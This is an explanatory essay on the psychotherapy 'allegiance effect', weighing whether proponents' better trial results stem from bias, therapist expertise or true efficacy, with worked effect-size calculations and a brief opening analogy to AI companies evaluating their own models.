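# Allegiance versus expertise as explanations for proponents' better results

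## The finding that needs explaining

In psychotherapy research, investigators who favour a treatment tend to report better results for it than other investigators do. Psychologists call this pattern the allegiance association, and they have argued about its cause since Lester Luborsky raised the problem in 1975. The investigators' preference may distort their studies. But people who favour a therapy have often invented it or practised it for years, and they may get better results because they do it better. They may also favour it because it works. A similar puzzle now arises when companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) test their own models for dangerous abilities. The companies probably know best how to run such tests, but they may also benefit from finding little evidence of those abilities.

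### How a trial compares two therapies

In a randomized trial of psychotherapies, researchers recruit patients with the same diagnosis and assign them to treatments at random. Therapists usually follow a manual, under supervision, and afterwards the researchers measure everyone's symptoms on the same scale. With enough patients, random assignment makes the groups similar in age, severity and prospects, so a difference at the end should come from the treatments or from something that accompanied them. For example, in a trial that Litz and colleagues published in 2021, 122 marines and sailors with posttraumatic stress disorder (PTSD) received either adaptive disclosure, a therapy for military trauma, or a form of cognitive processing therapy, which works on patients' beliefs about what happened to them.

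The comparator is the treatment that a therapy is compared with. It can be a rival therapy, patients' usual care, or a place on a waiting list.

Trials use different symptom scales, so researchers convert results into a common unit, the effect size *d*:

*d* = (difference between the two groups' average outcomes) ÷ (standard deviation of the outcomes)

Suppose one group of patients finishes with an average of 25 points on a symptom scale, the other finishes with 30, and the standard deviation is 20. Then *d* is 5/20, or 0.25. If scores follow a bell curve, about 60% of the first group end up better off than the average patient in the second. If *d* were 0, the share would be 50%. Many papers report Hedges' *g*, which is *d* with a correction for small samples.

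The size of the advantage depends heavily on the comparator. Maddox and Berle (2024), in *Allegiance effects in cognitive processing therapy (CPT) for posttraumatic stress disorder (PTSD)*, pooled 20 CPT trials, including the one by Litz and colleagues, and found an advantage of 0.40. When they dropped the three trials that used a waiting list or similar comparator, the advantage fell to 0.25.

Drug trials have a safeguard that psychotherapy trials lack. A manufacturer can put the drug and the placebo into identical capsules, so that neither doctor nor patient knows who got which. In a psychotherapy trial, the therapist has to know which therapy she is giving, and the patient experiences it directly. Researchers can keep the people who rate symptoms from knowing which therapy each patient received, but the investigators who choose, train and supervise the therapists do know. If those investigators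 prefer one therapy, their preference could affect how they do each of these tasks.

### Measuring a preference

Researcher allegiance is a researcher's preference for one of the treatments under study, or belief that it is superior. Some definitions include more. In 1999, Steven Hollon described allegiance as interest and expertise in one treatment and neither in the alternative. That may well describe the typical proponent, but his definition makes expertise part of allegiance, and the dispute is about whether expertise or preference produces the better results.

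Researchers rarely declare their preferences. Dragioti, Dimoliatis and Evangelou (2015), in *Disclosure of researcher allegiance in meta-analyses and randomised controlled trials of psychotherapy*, found signs of allegiance in 793 of 1,198 trials, only 25 of which disclosed it. The low rate of disclosure is harder to dispute than the count of 793, which is generous. Any score above 0 on their 5-point scale counted as allegiance, and a paper could score 1 by explaining one treatment more fully than the other. They also drew only on reviews that contained at least one allegiant trial.

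So someone else usually has to infer the preference. One way is to ask colleagues who know the researcher, and another is to ask the researcher. Raters can also look through the researcher's earlier publications. The commonest approach is "reprint analysis", in which raters read the trial's own report and score it for signs. Maddox and Berle used a seven-item scale that Yulish and colleagues devised in 2017. Raters apply it to each treatment in the trial separately:

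| Sign in the published paper | Points |
|---|---|
| An author developed the treatment or advocates it | +1 |
| In addition, authors supervised its therapists or treated patients themselves, or its therapists had extensive training in it | +1 |
| Its therapists got more training or supervision than those in the other group | +1 |
| Its patients got more face-to-face time | +1 |
| Its supervisor is not a recognised expert in it | −1 |
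| The researchers cut or reordered its manual in a way that should weaken it | −1 |
| The researchers barred its therapists from doing what any reasonable therapist would do | −1 |

In the paper by Litz and colleagues, Maddox and Berle found a sentence reporting that an earlier trial of adaptive disclosure was "well-received, well-tolerated and led to large effect size reductions in PTSD". They counted this as advocacy, so adaptive disclosure gets a point on the first item. The raters then score it on the other six items, score cognitive processing therapy on all seven, and subtract one total from the other. The difference shows which therapy the trial leans towards and by how much. Across the 17 trials with an active comparator, the average lean was 0.88 points towards cognitive processing therapy.

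This method has known weaknesses. Authors often write the introduction after they have seen the results, so a favorable description of a treatment may reflect how the trial came out. Berman and colleagues checked for this in 1985 by comparing researchers' current papers with their previous ones, and found no significant difference in the signs of allegiance. The method also makes a terse paper look neutral, because Maddox and Berle scored an item as zero whenever the paper gave too little information.

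A less familiar weakness that matters more here is that three of the seven items concern training, supervision or the supervisor's standing as an expert. A team that scores high on them may be biased toward the therapy, good at it, or both. Other scales have the same problem, including the one Dragioti and colleagues used, which gives its top score to authors who developed the treatment and also trained or supervised the therapists. When such "allegiance" scores correlate with results, some of the correlation may therefore be with skill.

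### The size of the association

The best-known and largest estimate comes from Luborsky, Diguer and colleagues (1999). In *The Researcher's Own Therapy Allegiances*, they reviewed 29 treatment comparisons and rated the investigators' allegiance using three sources: the investigators' papers, colleagues who knew them well, and the investigators themselves. The colleagues' ratings and the self-ratings agreed only moderately, but each of the three measures correlated significantly with the outcomes of the comparisons. Together they explained 69% of the variance in outcomes.

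The 69% does not support a claim about causes, though later authors have often read it as one. Leichsenring, Abbass and colleagues (2016), for instance, cite it to support the claim that researchers' allegiances "heavily influence" the results of comparative studies.

"Variance explained" is the square of a correlation. The correlation here is about 0.83, but it doesn't show which variable influenced the other. The figure would be the same if preferences had shaped the results, if earlier results had shaped the preferences, or if skill had produced the results and happened to correlate with preference. Berman and Reich (2010) make this point in *Investigator allegiance and the evaluation of psychotherapy outcome research* by distinguishing a potential confound from a proved causal effect. The colleagues' ratings complicate the interpretation because a colleague who knows a researcher well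 has probably also heard how the researcher's trials turned out.

The 69% refers to the spread among 29 comparisons between treatments, not to how much patients improved. That spread may be small. *The Dodo bird verdict is alive and well* (Luborsky, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2002), named after the old claim that all therapies do about equally well, found only small differences between therapies, and these tended to shrink further after a correction for allegiance. A preference could account for most of a small spread and still make little difference to any one trial.

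Finally, 29 comparisons is a small sample. If we treat them as independent and the three ratings as a single score, the 95% confidence interval around 69% is roughly 44% to 84%.

A broader estimate, from *Researcher allegiance in psychotherapy outcome research* (Munder, Brütsch and colleagues, 2013), is much lower. It pools 30 meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of other studies) of the association, adjusting for trials that appeared in more than one. The average correlation was 0.262, which, squared, gives about 7% of the variance, a tenth of the 1999 figure. The association held across different treatments, patient groups and ways of rating allegiance.

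The correlation of 0.83 found by Luborsky's team more likely reflects a small and perhaps unusual sample than better measurement of allegiance. Noisy ratings do weaken a correlation, but for noise alone to reduce 0.83 to 0.26, the usual ratings would have to be about 90% noise, which seems far too much. The better estimate to use is therefore 0.26, although the association behind it also varied with whether the meta-analysts were themselves attached to the idea that allegiance causes bias.

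Neither number gives the size of the effect in units that matter to a patient. Dragioti, Dimoliatis and colleagues (2015) come closer in *A systematic appraisal of allegiance effect in randomized controlled trials of psychotherapy*. They took 240 trials from 30 reviews, nearly all comparing a therapy with a waiting list, usual care or something similar, and measured how much more favourable the results were when an author had a tie to the therapy. The odds ratio in favour of the therapy was 1.31 times as large in trials with such a tie (95% interval 1.03 to 1.66), which converts to an extra *d* of about 0.15 (0.02 to 0.28). When an author had both developed the therapy and trained or supervised the therapists, the multiplier rose to 2.39, though this rests on only six reviews and the interval is very wide. One would expect trials with this combination to have both the strongest preference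 for the therapy and the most skill in delivering it.

Results for single families of therapy are less consistent. Goldberg and Tucker (2020), in *Allegiance effects in mindfulness-based interventions for psychiatric disorders*, re-analysed 60 comparisons of mindfulness programmes with other psychological treatments, in which mindfulness had done better by 0.13 on average. They found no evidence that it was superior in the trials where allegiance was absent or balanced. Braus, Flückiger and Gräfenkämper (2026) studied systemic therapy, which treats problems through the patient's family and other relationships. They found that allegiance played a role in trials with children and adolescents, but for adults they point instead to the trials' general risk of bias.

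Maddox and Berle found no significant association between allegiance and effect size for cognitive processing therapy, and concluded that there is no evidence that allegiance has unduly influenced that literature. That is true, but their data could hardly have ruled out such an influence. Each additional point of allegiance to the therapy was associated with an effect size 0.07 larger, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.19. At the top of that interval, the average allegiance of 0.88 points would account for 0.17 of the therapy's 0.25 advantage over active comparators. At the central estimate, it would account for 0.06.

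The same caution applies to *Allegiance and Treatment Quality as Moderators of the Comparative Effectiveness of Psychotherapy?*, in which Schünemann, Jansen and colleagues (2025) examined 50 studies of humanistic therapies, a family that includes client-centred and gestalt therapy. Allegiance was a significant predictor in two of their five outcome comparisons, and they report no clear evidence that it mattered. But in studies where the researchers leaned against the humanistic therapy, the rival therapies led on symptoms by 0.32 at the end of treatment and 0.37 at follow-up, compared with 0.13 and 0.16 in the remaining studies. The differences, 0.19 and 0.21, are nearly the same size, though only the one at follow-up was statistically significant. These results look more like imprecise estimates of a modest association than evidence against one.

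### Three explanations

An association of this kind, then, probably exists in much of the literature, and it is a good deal smaller than its most famous estimate. One way to lay out the possible causes is to split the result of a trial into parts:

observed difference = *E* + *S* + *B* + chance

Here *E* is the difference the two treatments would show if both were delivered with equal skill, *S* is the difference due to more skilful delivery of one of them, and *B* is whatever the study's design, conduct, analysis or reporting adds. Researchers' allegiance could be correlated with any of the three.

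According to the *bias explanation*, researchers who want a therapy to win may, without intending to deceive, choose a weak comparator or leave a disappointing trial unpublished. If so, the association between allegiance and better results should be strongest in loosely designed studies and should shrink when other people control the choices that a preference could affect. It should also appear when the two treatments are equally good.

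The *expertise explanation* attributes the association mainly to *S*. Proponents know the therapy well, and they train and supervise therapists who then use its techniques more faithfully (adherence) and better (competence). If this is right, the association should follow measured skill. It should also survive strict analysis and honest reporting, because the patients really did get better, and it should fade when proponents of each treatment deliver their own. The explanation also assumes that skill makes a real difference to patients' outcomes, which is not certain.

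The *true-efficacy explanation* reverses the direction of causation. Researchers see which treatments work and come to prefer them, so allegiance depends on *E*. *Is the allegiance effect an epiphenomenon of true efficacy differences between treatments?* (Munder, Flückiger and colleagues, 2012) presents this as the main rival to bias. If it is right, the favoured treatment should also win when neutral or even hostile researchers test it. *E* barely varies among trials that all compare the same two treatments, so in those trials researchers' preferences should no longer predict which treatment wins.

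More than one explanation can be true at once. A therapy might be slightly better than its rival and attract keen researchers for that reason. Those researchers might then train its therapists better and also write a flattering account of the results. The explanations can also overlap. If a team trains its own therapists for months and the comparator's therapists for an afternoon, its preference for its own therapy has created the difference in skill that leads to the difference in results.

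Those who attribute proponents' better results to bias want reviewers to correct for allegiance. Those who attribute them to expertise or true efficacy reply that the correction would itself introduce error, as Dragioti and colleagues note in both of their papers. Suppose a team reports an advantage of 0.30 for its own therapy, and true efficacy (*E*), the team's skill (*S*) and bias (*B*) each contribute 0.10. A reviewer who removes everything associated with allegiance may end up at zero, while one who removes nothing stays at 0.30. The right answer is 0.10 for a health service choosing between the two therapies in equally skilled hands, and 0.20 for a patient who could be treated by that team.

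## How much of the advantage skill can explain

The 1999 review by Luborsky's team appeared with several commentaries, and some of the commentators thought its measure of allegiance mostly reflected expertise. They can be right only if proponents' therapists are more skilful than the others and skill affects patients' outcomes.

### The expertise argument

Thase (1999), in *What is the investigator allegiance effect*, accepted that allegiance is associated with better results, but argued that it was "most likely a proxy measure" for the team's expertise with the new therapy, combined with a comparator that was less credible and less faithfully delivered. He expected the association to be largest early in a therapy's history, when researchers often test it against "pseudotherapies" or general support. He thought it unlikely to appear at all in a trial where professionals rigorously deliver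 a credible comparator.

The team's expertise belongs to *S*, the difference due to more skilful delivery. The weak comparator is harder to classify. If its therapists are half-trained, it adds to *S*. If it is an empty treatment that nobody would expect to work, it adds to *E*, because the favoured therapy is in fact better. And if the investigators picked it because they wanted their therapy to win, it is an example of bias. So even if the association fades as comparators improve, that will not settle whether it came from expertise or bias.

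The trials of humanistic therapies that Schünemann and colleagues examined give some idea of how much a poor comparator matters. Many used the humanistic therapy as the control condition, and only about half of the humanistic treatments qualified as "bona fide". When the humanistic treatment qualified, the rival therapies led on symptoms by 0.19 both at the end of treatment and at follow-up. When it did not, or the paper left this unclear, the rivals led by 0.30 at the end of treatment and 0.35 at follow-up. Neither difference between the two groups was statistically significant, but both are in the direction Thase would expect and not much smaller than the differences associated with allegiance in the same studies.

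This measure of quality has the same defect as the allegiance scales, in reverse. A treatment counted as bona fide if it met two of five criteria. One was that trained therapists delivered it, but two others were that an author mentioned the therapy on a personal website and that an author had published on it before. Those last two are signs of interest in the therapy, and a rater of allegiance could score them too.

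Some of the difficulty comes from differing definitions of allegiance. Schünemann and colleagues quote the definition from Yan Leykin and Robert DeRubeis's *Allegiance in Psychotherapy Outcome Research* (2009), which is "a belief in the superiority of a treatment", usually along with a belief in the theory behind it. Unlike Hollon, Leykin and DeRubeis leave out expertise. According to Maddox and Berle, they reserve "allegiance bias" for cases where allegiance accounts for some or all of a treatment's apparent effect. Their narrower definition is more useful here because one can then ask what happens when a believer's therapists are not especially skilled.

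Shaw (1999), another of that year's commentators, was more interested in using the allegiance effect than in removing it. In *How to use the allegiance effect to maximize competence and therapeutic outcomes*, he called it the "Mecca effect" and wrote that depression researchers had several treatments they trusted but did not appreciate how poorly they were doing at making the benefits last. He argued that if allegiance improves outcomes and "therapist-students" can reproduce the improvement, it would be wise to make the most of it for patients.

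The second condition is harder to meet. A skill that students can learn is worth paying for because it can help their patients, which a bias in the founders' studies cannot do. In a 2011 article on depression, Hollon himself observed that few treatments prove as effective as they first appear in trials at the centres where they originated. Skill that is hard to pass on to other therapists would produce this pattern, but so would bias, or luck in the early trials that made a therapy famous.

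### Cognitive therapy at two universities

The clearest case for the expertise explanation is a trial of depression treatments at the University of Pennsylvania and Vanderbilt University. DeRubeis, Hollon and colleagues (2005), in *Cognitive therapy vs medications in the treatment of moderate to severe depression*, randomly assigned 240 outpatients to three groups. Sixty had 16 weeks of cognitive therapy, which teaches patients to notice and test the beliefs that feed their depression. Another 120 took the antidepressant paroxetine for 16 weeks, with lithium or a second antidepressant if they needed it. The remaining 60 took a placebo pill for eight weeks.

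At eight weeks, 50% of the patients on medication had responded, compared with 43% of those in cognitive therapy and 25% of those on placebo. By 16 weeks, the response rate was 58% for both medication and cognitive therapy. Remission, meaning that few symptoms remained, was slightly more common with medication (46%) than with cognitive therapy (40%).

Overall, cognitive therapy roughly matched medication, but medication did significantly better at Vanderbilt, with no significant difference at Pennsylvania. Vanderbilt's cognitive therapists were less experienced, and the researchers concluded that matching medication "may depend on a high level of therapist experience or expertise".

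This contrast is useful because both sites had a leader who thought well of cognitive therapy. According to Vanderbilt University's press release on the trial, *Research challenges current guidelines on treating moderate to severe depression*, Hollon and Richard Shelton led the work at Vanderbilt, and DeRubeis and Jay Amsterdam led it at Pennsylvania. Hollon told the university that "you can do virtually anything with cognitive behavioral therapy" that medication can do. While the trial was still running, DeRubeis argued in The Pennsylvania Gazette's *My Shrink's OK, Your Pill's OK* that cognitive therapy had done as well as medication for severe depression, though he also called medicines as potent as the best psychotherapies.

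Public statements are a crude guide to allegiance, and Hollon made his after the results were in. The views of Shelton and Amsterdam, both psychiatrists, also matter. The pairing resembles the recommendation in Jacobson and Hollon's *Prospects for future comparisons between drugs and psychotherapy* (1996) to control for allegiance within each site. But a lack of belief in cognitive therapy can hardly explain why it lost at Vanderbilt. If a leader's preference were enough to produce good results, Hollon's site should have produced them.

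DeRubeis and colleagues found that the sites differed in their patients as well as in their therapists' experience, and judged that both differences contributed. In this trial, people who had a personality disorder as well as depression did better on medication, and people without one did better in cognitive therapy. At a site with more patients who had personality disorders, cognitive therapy could therefore do worse than medication even if the therapists were excellent.

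The samples at each site were also small. If the sites recruited equally, about 30 patients at each had cognitive therapy and 60 had medication, so a difference had to reach roughly 0.44 standard deviations to be statistically significant. That is a large gap between two treatments that did equally well overall, and significant differences in small samples tend to be overestimates. Thirty patients also need only a few therapists, so comparing experienced with inexperienced therapists partly means comparing a few individuals.

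Better evidence comes from what happened next at Vanderbilt. Hollon (2011) recounts in *Cognitive and Behavior Therapy in the Treatment and Prevention of Depression* that the therapists there had extra training and supervision during the trial, and needed it to bring their patients' results up to the level at Pennsylvania. The clinic and its leaders stayed the same while the therapists' skill presumably rose. This is still weaker evidence than an experiment would give, because nobody randomized the timing of the training and later patients may have been easier to treat, and Hollon is describing his own site.

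A proponent can always say that a therapy lost because the therapists weren't good enough. Hollon (2020) describes cognitive therapy as at least as efficacious as medication when "adequately implemented". This may well be true, but if proponents judge whether a trial implemented the therapy adequately only after seeing the result, no trial can count against the therapy. The claim can be tested only if someone assesses the therapists' skill without knowing how their patients did.

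Earlier trials show a similar pattern, with the same difficulty. In a large trial by the US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH), medication and interpersonal therapy, which works on patients' relationships, beat placebo among the more severely depressed, but cognitive therapy did not. Hollon points out that cognitive therapy did as well as medication at the one site with prior experience of it, though the differences between sites were not significant. In a later trial in Seattle, medication and a simpler behavioural therapy beat placebo in severe depression, but cognitive therapy again did not. Hollon writes that the cognitive therapists in Seattle were no more expert at the start than those at Vanderbilt and did not get the extra training.

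DeRubeis and two graduate students analyzed the raw data from the NIMH trial and three others. Medication had very similar effects in all four trials, while the effects of cognitive therapy varied and were worst in the NIMH trial. One would expect this if the effects of cognitive therapy depend on who delivers it and those of medication mostly do not. But the NIMH comparison involved only 53 severely depressed patients, 26 of them in cognitive therapy. With so few patients, chance alone could easily move the difference between treatments by half a standard deviation.

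Hollon also admits that advocates of cognitive therapy ran most of the earliest comparisons with medication, and that one could question whether the medication was adequate. The therapy did at least as well as drugs in those trials. So the advocates may have had both skilled therapists and a weak comparator, the combination Thase described.

When every site trains its therapists well, the differences between sites may disappear. In *Allegiance Bias and Therapist Effects* (2011), Wilson, Wilfley and colleagues compared interpersonal therapy, guided self-help based on cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), and a behavioural weight-loss programme for binge eating disorder, in a trial whose investigators favoured different treatments. The relative effectiveness of the treatments did not differ between sites. The expertise explanation predicts this result if training had made the therapists similarly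 skilled. The same result would be expected if good controls had prevented bias, which is how Wilson and colleagues interpret it.

### What competence ratings predict

Rating therapists' skill is a more direct way to find out whether it matters. Researchers record therapy sessions, and trained experts score the therapists' adherence and competence from the recordings. The researchers then check whether patients of the higher-scoring therapists improved more.

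Early evidence gave little support to the expertise explanation. Webb, DeRubeis and Barber (2010), in *Therapist adherence/competence and treatment outcome*, pooled 32 samples and found that outcome had a correlation of 0.02 with adherence and 0.07 with competence, neither significantly different from zero. One possibility they raised was that adherence and competence "play little role in determining symptom change", at least in the therapies they covered. Their paper is the strongest evidence that skill hardly matters, although DeRubeis had earlier linked cognitive therapy's results to the experience of its therapists.

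Later writers sometimes repeat these figures in a different form. Schünemann and colleagues cite effects of 0.14 for competence and 0.04 for adherence, which equal Webb's correlations converted to *d*. These are probably the same evidence, so they should not count twice.

Power, Noble and colleagues (2022), in *Associations between treatment adherence-competence-integrity (ACI) and adult psychotherapy outcomes*, analysed a larger set of 62 studies with over 8,000 patients. They again found no significant association between adherence and outcome. In 32 samples where the analysis treated every patient as an independent case, competence correlated with outcome at 0.17 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.26). Only seven samples used hierarchical analysis, which takes into account that several patients share a therapist, and in these the correlation was 0.03 (95% interval −0.15 to 0.21).

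The 0.03 does not refute the 0.17, since the wide interval around it includes 0.17. The two analyses also measure somewhat different things. Some therapists get better results than others, and Power and colleagues suggest that warmth and interpersonal skill are the main reason. A rater who likes a therapist's manner may score her technique higher too, so the simple correlation for technique could include the effects of her manner. A hierarchical analysis is meant to remove such differences between therapists. But the expertise explanation depends on differences between therapists, because a proponent's clinic employs different people from other clinics. Removing those differences may also remove part of the effect of expertise that the analysis should measure.

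Power and colleagues also looked at integrity, which combines adherence, competence and keeping the therapy distinct from others. It correlated with outcome at 0.15 in simple analyses (four samples) and 0.23 in hierarchical ones (three samples). These results are the most favorable to the expertise explanation, but the samples are few and the original researchers did not agree on what integrity meant.

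The correlation between competence and outcome varied widely among the 32 samples. A rough calculation from that spread suggests that the correlation in a new setting could lie anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.6. Competence mattered most in cognitive therapy and in the treatment of anxiety and depression. In emotion-focused therapy and in treatments for addiction, the more competent therapists had, if anything, slightly worse results.

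Other estimates for depression are also higher. *Teacher Competence in Mindfulness-Based Cognitive Therapy for Depression* reports that the five depression studies in Webb's review gave a correlation of 0.28. A 2014 meta-analysis of seven CBT studies, which Power and colleagues describe, found 0.24 overall and 0.38 for depression. So the trial at Pennsylvania and Vanderbilt may have come from the area of psychotherapy where skill matters most. Hollon thinks that even within depression, only severe or complicated cases need an expert, and that almost any reasonable treatment helps people with milder depression.

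In a large study of routine care, Branson and colleagues followed 43 CBT therapists and 1,247 patients with depression or anxiety and found no overall association between competence and outcome. But according to *The influence of therapy quality on outcomes from behavioural activation*, the most competent 10% of those therapists had better results than the rest, and the least competent 10% had the worst. If that result holds up, it would support the expertise explanation, because a therapy's inventor and her students are probably in the top 10%. However, researchers who find no overall trend can often find a difference at the extremes, and each of these groups had only about four therapists.

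### How large the skill gap would have to be

These correlations can be turned into a rough limit on how much of an advantage skill explains. The contribution of skill, *S*, depends on how much better one team is and on how much that helps:

*S* = slope × skill gap

The gap is the difference between the two teams' average competence, measured in standard deviations of competence among therapists. The slope is how much outcomes improve, also in standard deviations, when competence rises by one standard deviation. If competence causes the improvement and the relation is a straight line, the slope equals the correlation between competence and outcome.

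If a team's allegiance leans three points toward its own therapy, then at 0.10 a point it would report an advantage of 0.30 for that therapy. If results improve by 0.17 for each standard deviation of therapist skill, skill can explain the whole advantage only if the proponents' therapists are on average 0.30 ÷ 0.17, or about 1.8, standard deviations more skilled than the other side's. The average therapist on the proponents' side would then have to be better than about 96% of the therapists on the other side. If the slope is really 0.40, the gap is 0.75 standard deviations, and the average therapist on the proponents' side has to be better than only 77%.

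The table repeats the calculation for the published slopes. It also includes an advantage of 0.15. In the trials Dragioti and colleagues examined, a therapy did better by roughly that much when an author had a tie to it.

| Source of the slope | Slope | Gap needed to explain 0.15 | Gap needed to explain 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power and colleagues, hierarchical analyses | 0.03 | 5.0 | 10.0 |
| Webb and colleagues, all therapies | 0.07 | 2.1 | 4.3 |
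| Power and colleagues, simple analyses | 0.17 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| 2014 meta-analysis, CBT overall | 0.24 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| Webb and colleagues, depression only | 0.28 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| 2014 meta-analysis, CBT for depression | 0.38 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Power and colleagues also express their 0.17 as a *d* of 0.34, which is the difference in outcome between two groups of therapists whose average competence differs by two standard deviations. This is the same slope applied to a very large gap in competence, so the 0.34 does not mean that skill can explain the whole 0.30 advantage.

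There are good reasons to think that the measured slopes are too low. One is that the ratings are noisy. The studies in Power's review rated about a third of the sessions on average, and a therapist can look clumsy with a difficult patient and excellent with an easy one. *Quality of cognitive-behavioural therapy in routine psychiatric care* notes that raters need several sessions to judge competence reliably. How far this noise weakens a correlation depends on the reliability of the ratings:

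measured correlation = true correlation × √reliability

Reliability is the share of the variation in ratings that reflects real differences in competence. If it is 0.5, a measured correlation of 0.17 implies a true one of about 0.24. Noise alone would reduce a true correlation of 0.40 to 0.17 only if reliability were 0.18, meaning that more than four-fifths of the variation in ratings was noise. That estimate seems too pessimistic for trained raters.

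The other reason is that researchers deliberately make the therapists in a trial alike by selecting them, training them to a standard and supervising them, so few bad therapists remain to compare with the good ones. Similarly, height would hardly predict success at basketball among professional players. As Power and colleagues argue, competence probably varies more in routine care, and the correlation could be stronger there.

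If reliability is 0.5 and competence varies 1.75 times as much among therapists in general as among those in trials, the two corrections together raise the slope from 0.17 to about 0.40. Both inputs are guesses, but neither is extreme, so a slope of 0.40 is possible.

Still, the correction for similar therapists helps less than it appears to, because it makes the unit of competence larger without making any given improvement in skill more useful. The required gap of 0.75 standard deviations for therapists in general equals about 1.3 of the smaller standard deviations found in trials, and the correction for noise had already brought the gap down to about that. The wider range does show that a gap that would be rare between two well-trained groups could be common between a specialist clinic and therapists who have had a short course.

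The slopes could also be too high because a therapist tends to look more competent with a patient who is already getting better. When a study had rated competence at several points, Power and colleagues used the rating closest to the end of therapy, by which time much of the improvement has usually happened. Some studies avoid this problem by checking whether competence predicts later improvement. Hollon cites one on cognitive therapy for depression, in which a therapist's competence predicted how the patient's symptoms changed afterwards, session by session. That makes it more likely that skill helps in that therapy, but the correlations from studies that ignored timing could still be too high.

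The difference in skill between two teams is harder to establish than the effect of skill on outcomes. Competence scales are usually specific to a therapy, so a good interpersonal therapist would score badly on a scale for cognitive therapy. Comparing two teams requires knowing how each ranks among therapists who practise its own method, and trials seldom provide the data for that.

A skill gap of between half and one standard deviation seems plausible when both teams are trained professionals. At one standard deviation, the average therapist on the better team outperforms 84% of the other team. With the general slope of 0.17, such gaps would contribute between 0.09 and 0.17 to the advantage. That would explain most or all of an advantage of 0.15, but only about a third to a half of an advantage of 0.30.

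For cognitive therapy in depression, the slope is 0.38, so the same gaps in skill would contribute between 0.19 and 0.38 and could explain the whole advantage of 0.30. Even the shortfall at Vanderbilt, if it was about 0.44, could be explained by a gap of only 1.2 standard deviations, or less if the patients' characteristics account for some of it. In emotion-focused therapy, more competent therapists did no better, so expertise explains little unless the ratings don't capture the skills that matter.

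## How preference can tilt a comparison

Skill can explain a modest advantage but often not all of a large one. Researchers who prefer a therapy also make many decisions that could favour it, from choosing the comparator to deciding whether to publish. A safeguard against bias in one decision may not prevent bias in another.

### Choosing the comparator

A researcher who expects a therapy to work better may compare it with a weak alternative. The trial then correctly shows that the therapy worked better than that alternative, but reveals little about why.

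Lundh, Petersson and Wolgast (2016), in *The neglect of treatment-construct validity in psychotherapy research*, discuss an example from borderline personality disorder. In the first controlled trial of mentalization-based treatment, the comparator was standard psychiatric care with no formal psychotherapy. The new treatment did better, as its theory predicts, but it would also have done better if any credible therapy designed for these patients worked, or if they simply benefited from talking to a professional regularly. The comparator was reasonable for testing whether patients would recover without the treatment, which was all the researchers wanted to know, but it couldn't support any larger claim.

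Supportive therapy is a less obvious case because it is a real treatment. Its therapists listen closely, respond with warmth and help patients explore their feelings. Researchers often use it as a control to test whether their own therapy's techniques add anything to attention and sympathy. To keep the two treatments distinct, they may remove parts of supportive therapy. For example, therapists providing it in a PTSD trial might be told to steer patients away from talking about the trauma, because the therapy being tested involves talking about it.

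Researchers also remove components from other kinds of control. Goldberg and Tucker mention a trial that compared mindfulness with a health education programme for anxiety. The researchers based the programme on an established course in managing chronic illness, but removed its relaxation and meditation exercises. This makes sense if the question is what meditation adds, but the trial can't show that mindfulness is better than the original course.

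Researchers rarely favour supportive therapy when they test it against another treatment. In *Can Psychotherapists Function as Their Own Controls?*, Falkenström, Markowitz and colleagues (2013) collected 39 trials in which the same therapists delivered both treatments. They could identify the control treatment in 38 comparisons, and it was a supportive therapy in 14 of them. They rated the trial researchers as favouring the other treatment in every trial that had a supportive group.

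That doesn't prove anyone weakened the control, but other evidence suggests that some researchers do. In the trials that Schünemann and colleagues examined, researchers who leaned against the humanistic therapy were also more likely to test a version that failed the "bona fide" criteria. Schünemann and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of non-directive supportive therapy for depression, which concluded that the therapy works as well as other psychological treatments once researchers' allegiance is taken into account.

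Goldberg and Tucker found a similar overlap: allegiance to mindfulness was stronger in trials whose comparators lacked an established evidence base. Mindfulness programmes beat those comparators by 0.22 but had no advantage over evidence-based treatments. After adjustment for allegiance, the gap between the two kinds of comparator shrank from 0.26 to 0.19, or to 0.15 with a simpler allegiance score, and was no longer statistically significant. Goldberg and Tucker suggest that allegiance may account for the gap, but more than half of it remained, so the strength of the comparator probably matters independently of allegiance.

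The most direct evidence on this route comes from *Testing the allegiance bias hypothesis* (Munder, Gerger and colleagues, 2011), which rated the methods of 79 comparisons of psychotherapies for depression or PTSD. The ratings covered random assignment, outcome assessment, the number of patients per therapist, how evenly the researchers had balanced the two treatments, and the treatments' "conceptual quality" (roughly, whether each was a proper therapy with a recognised rationale).

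Munder's team found that the association between researchers' allegiance and outcome was stronger in studies with weak methods, as the bias explanation predicts. They also found that differences in the treatments' conceptual quality accounted for part of the association. Researchers' allegiance predicted which treatment was better conceived, and the better-conceived treatment tended to have better outcomes. The team concluded that allegiance acts as a bias.

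The second finding is more informative because it identifies something that researchers control and a preference could plausibly change. But it is a correlation, and researchers may dislike a treatment because it is poorly conceived rather than the other way around. The first finding doesn't rule out skill as an explanation either, since teams that run careful trials may also train both sets of therapists more evenly.

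Dragioti and colleagues analyzed 240 trials and found no sign that allegiance mattered more in lower-quality studies. If anything, it mattered more in higher-quality ones, though the intervals were very wide. But their quality ratings covered random assignment, blinding and missing data, and the trials rarely included a rival therapy, so this is weak evidence about whether researchers weaken a rival therapy when their trial includes one.

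The natural safeguard is to ask therapists who practise the comparator to approve its manual before the trial starts. If they wouldn't treat their own patients the way the manual describes, the comparator is not the therapy it is named after.

### Choosing and training the therapists

Researchers may also staff the two treatments unequally. They know the best practitioners of their own method and may recruit whoever is available for the other. The resulting difference in patients' recovery is real, but the better therapists cause some of it.

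Lundh and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which differences between therapists accounted for about 5% of the variation in patients' outcomes. The square root of 0.05 is 0.22, so patients whose therapist is one standard deviation better than average do about 0.22 standard deviations better. Suppose a researcher staffed the favoured treatment only from the better half of the available therapists and the comparator from all of them. The favoured team would be about 0.8 standard deviations better on average, which would improve its patients' outcomes by 0.8 × 0.22, or about 0.18, standard deviations compared with the other team's. No researcher can sort therapists that accurately, so the real figure should be smaller. But even if each treatment had five therapists chosen at random, chance differences between the teams would typically shift the comparison by about 0.14 standard deviations.

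One safeguard is to have the same therapists deliver both treatments, so that neither treatment gets the warmer or more gifted therapists. Psychologists call this a crossed design. Falkenström and colleagues collected 39 trials that used it and rated the researchers' allegiance to each treatment from 0 to 3. A treatment scored 0 if the researchers merely said they would include it, and 3 if, for example, one of them had developed it. The difference between the two scores showed how strongly the researchers favored one treatment over the other.

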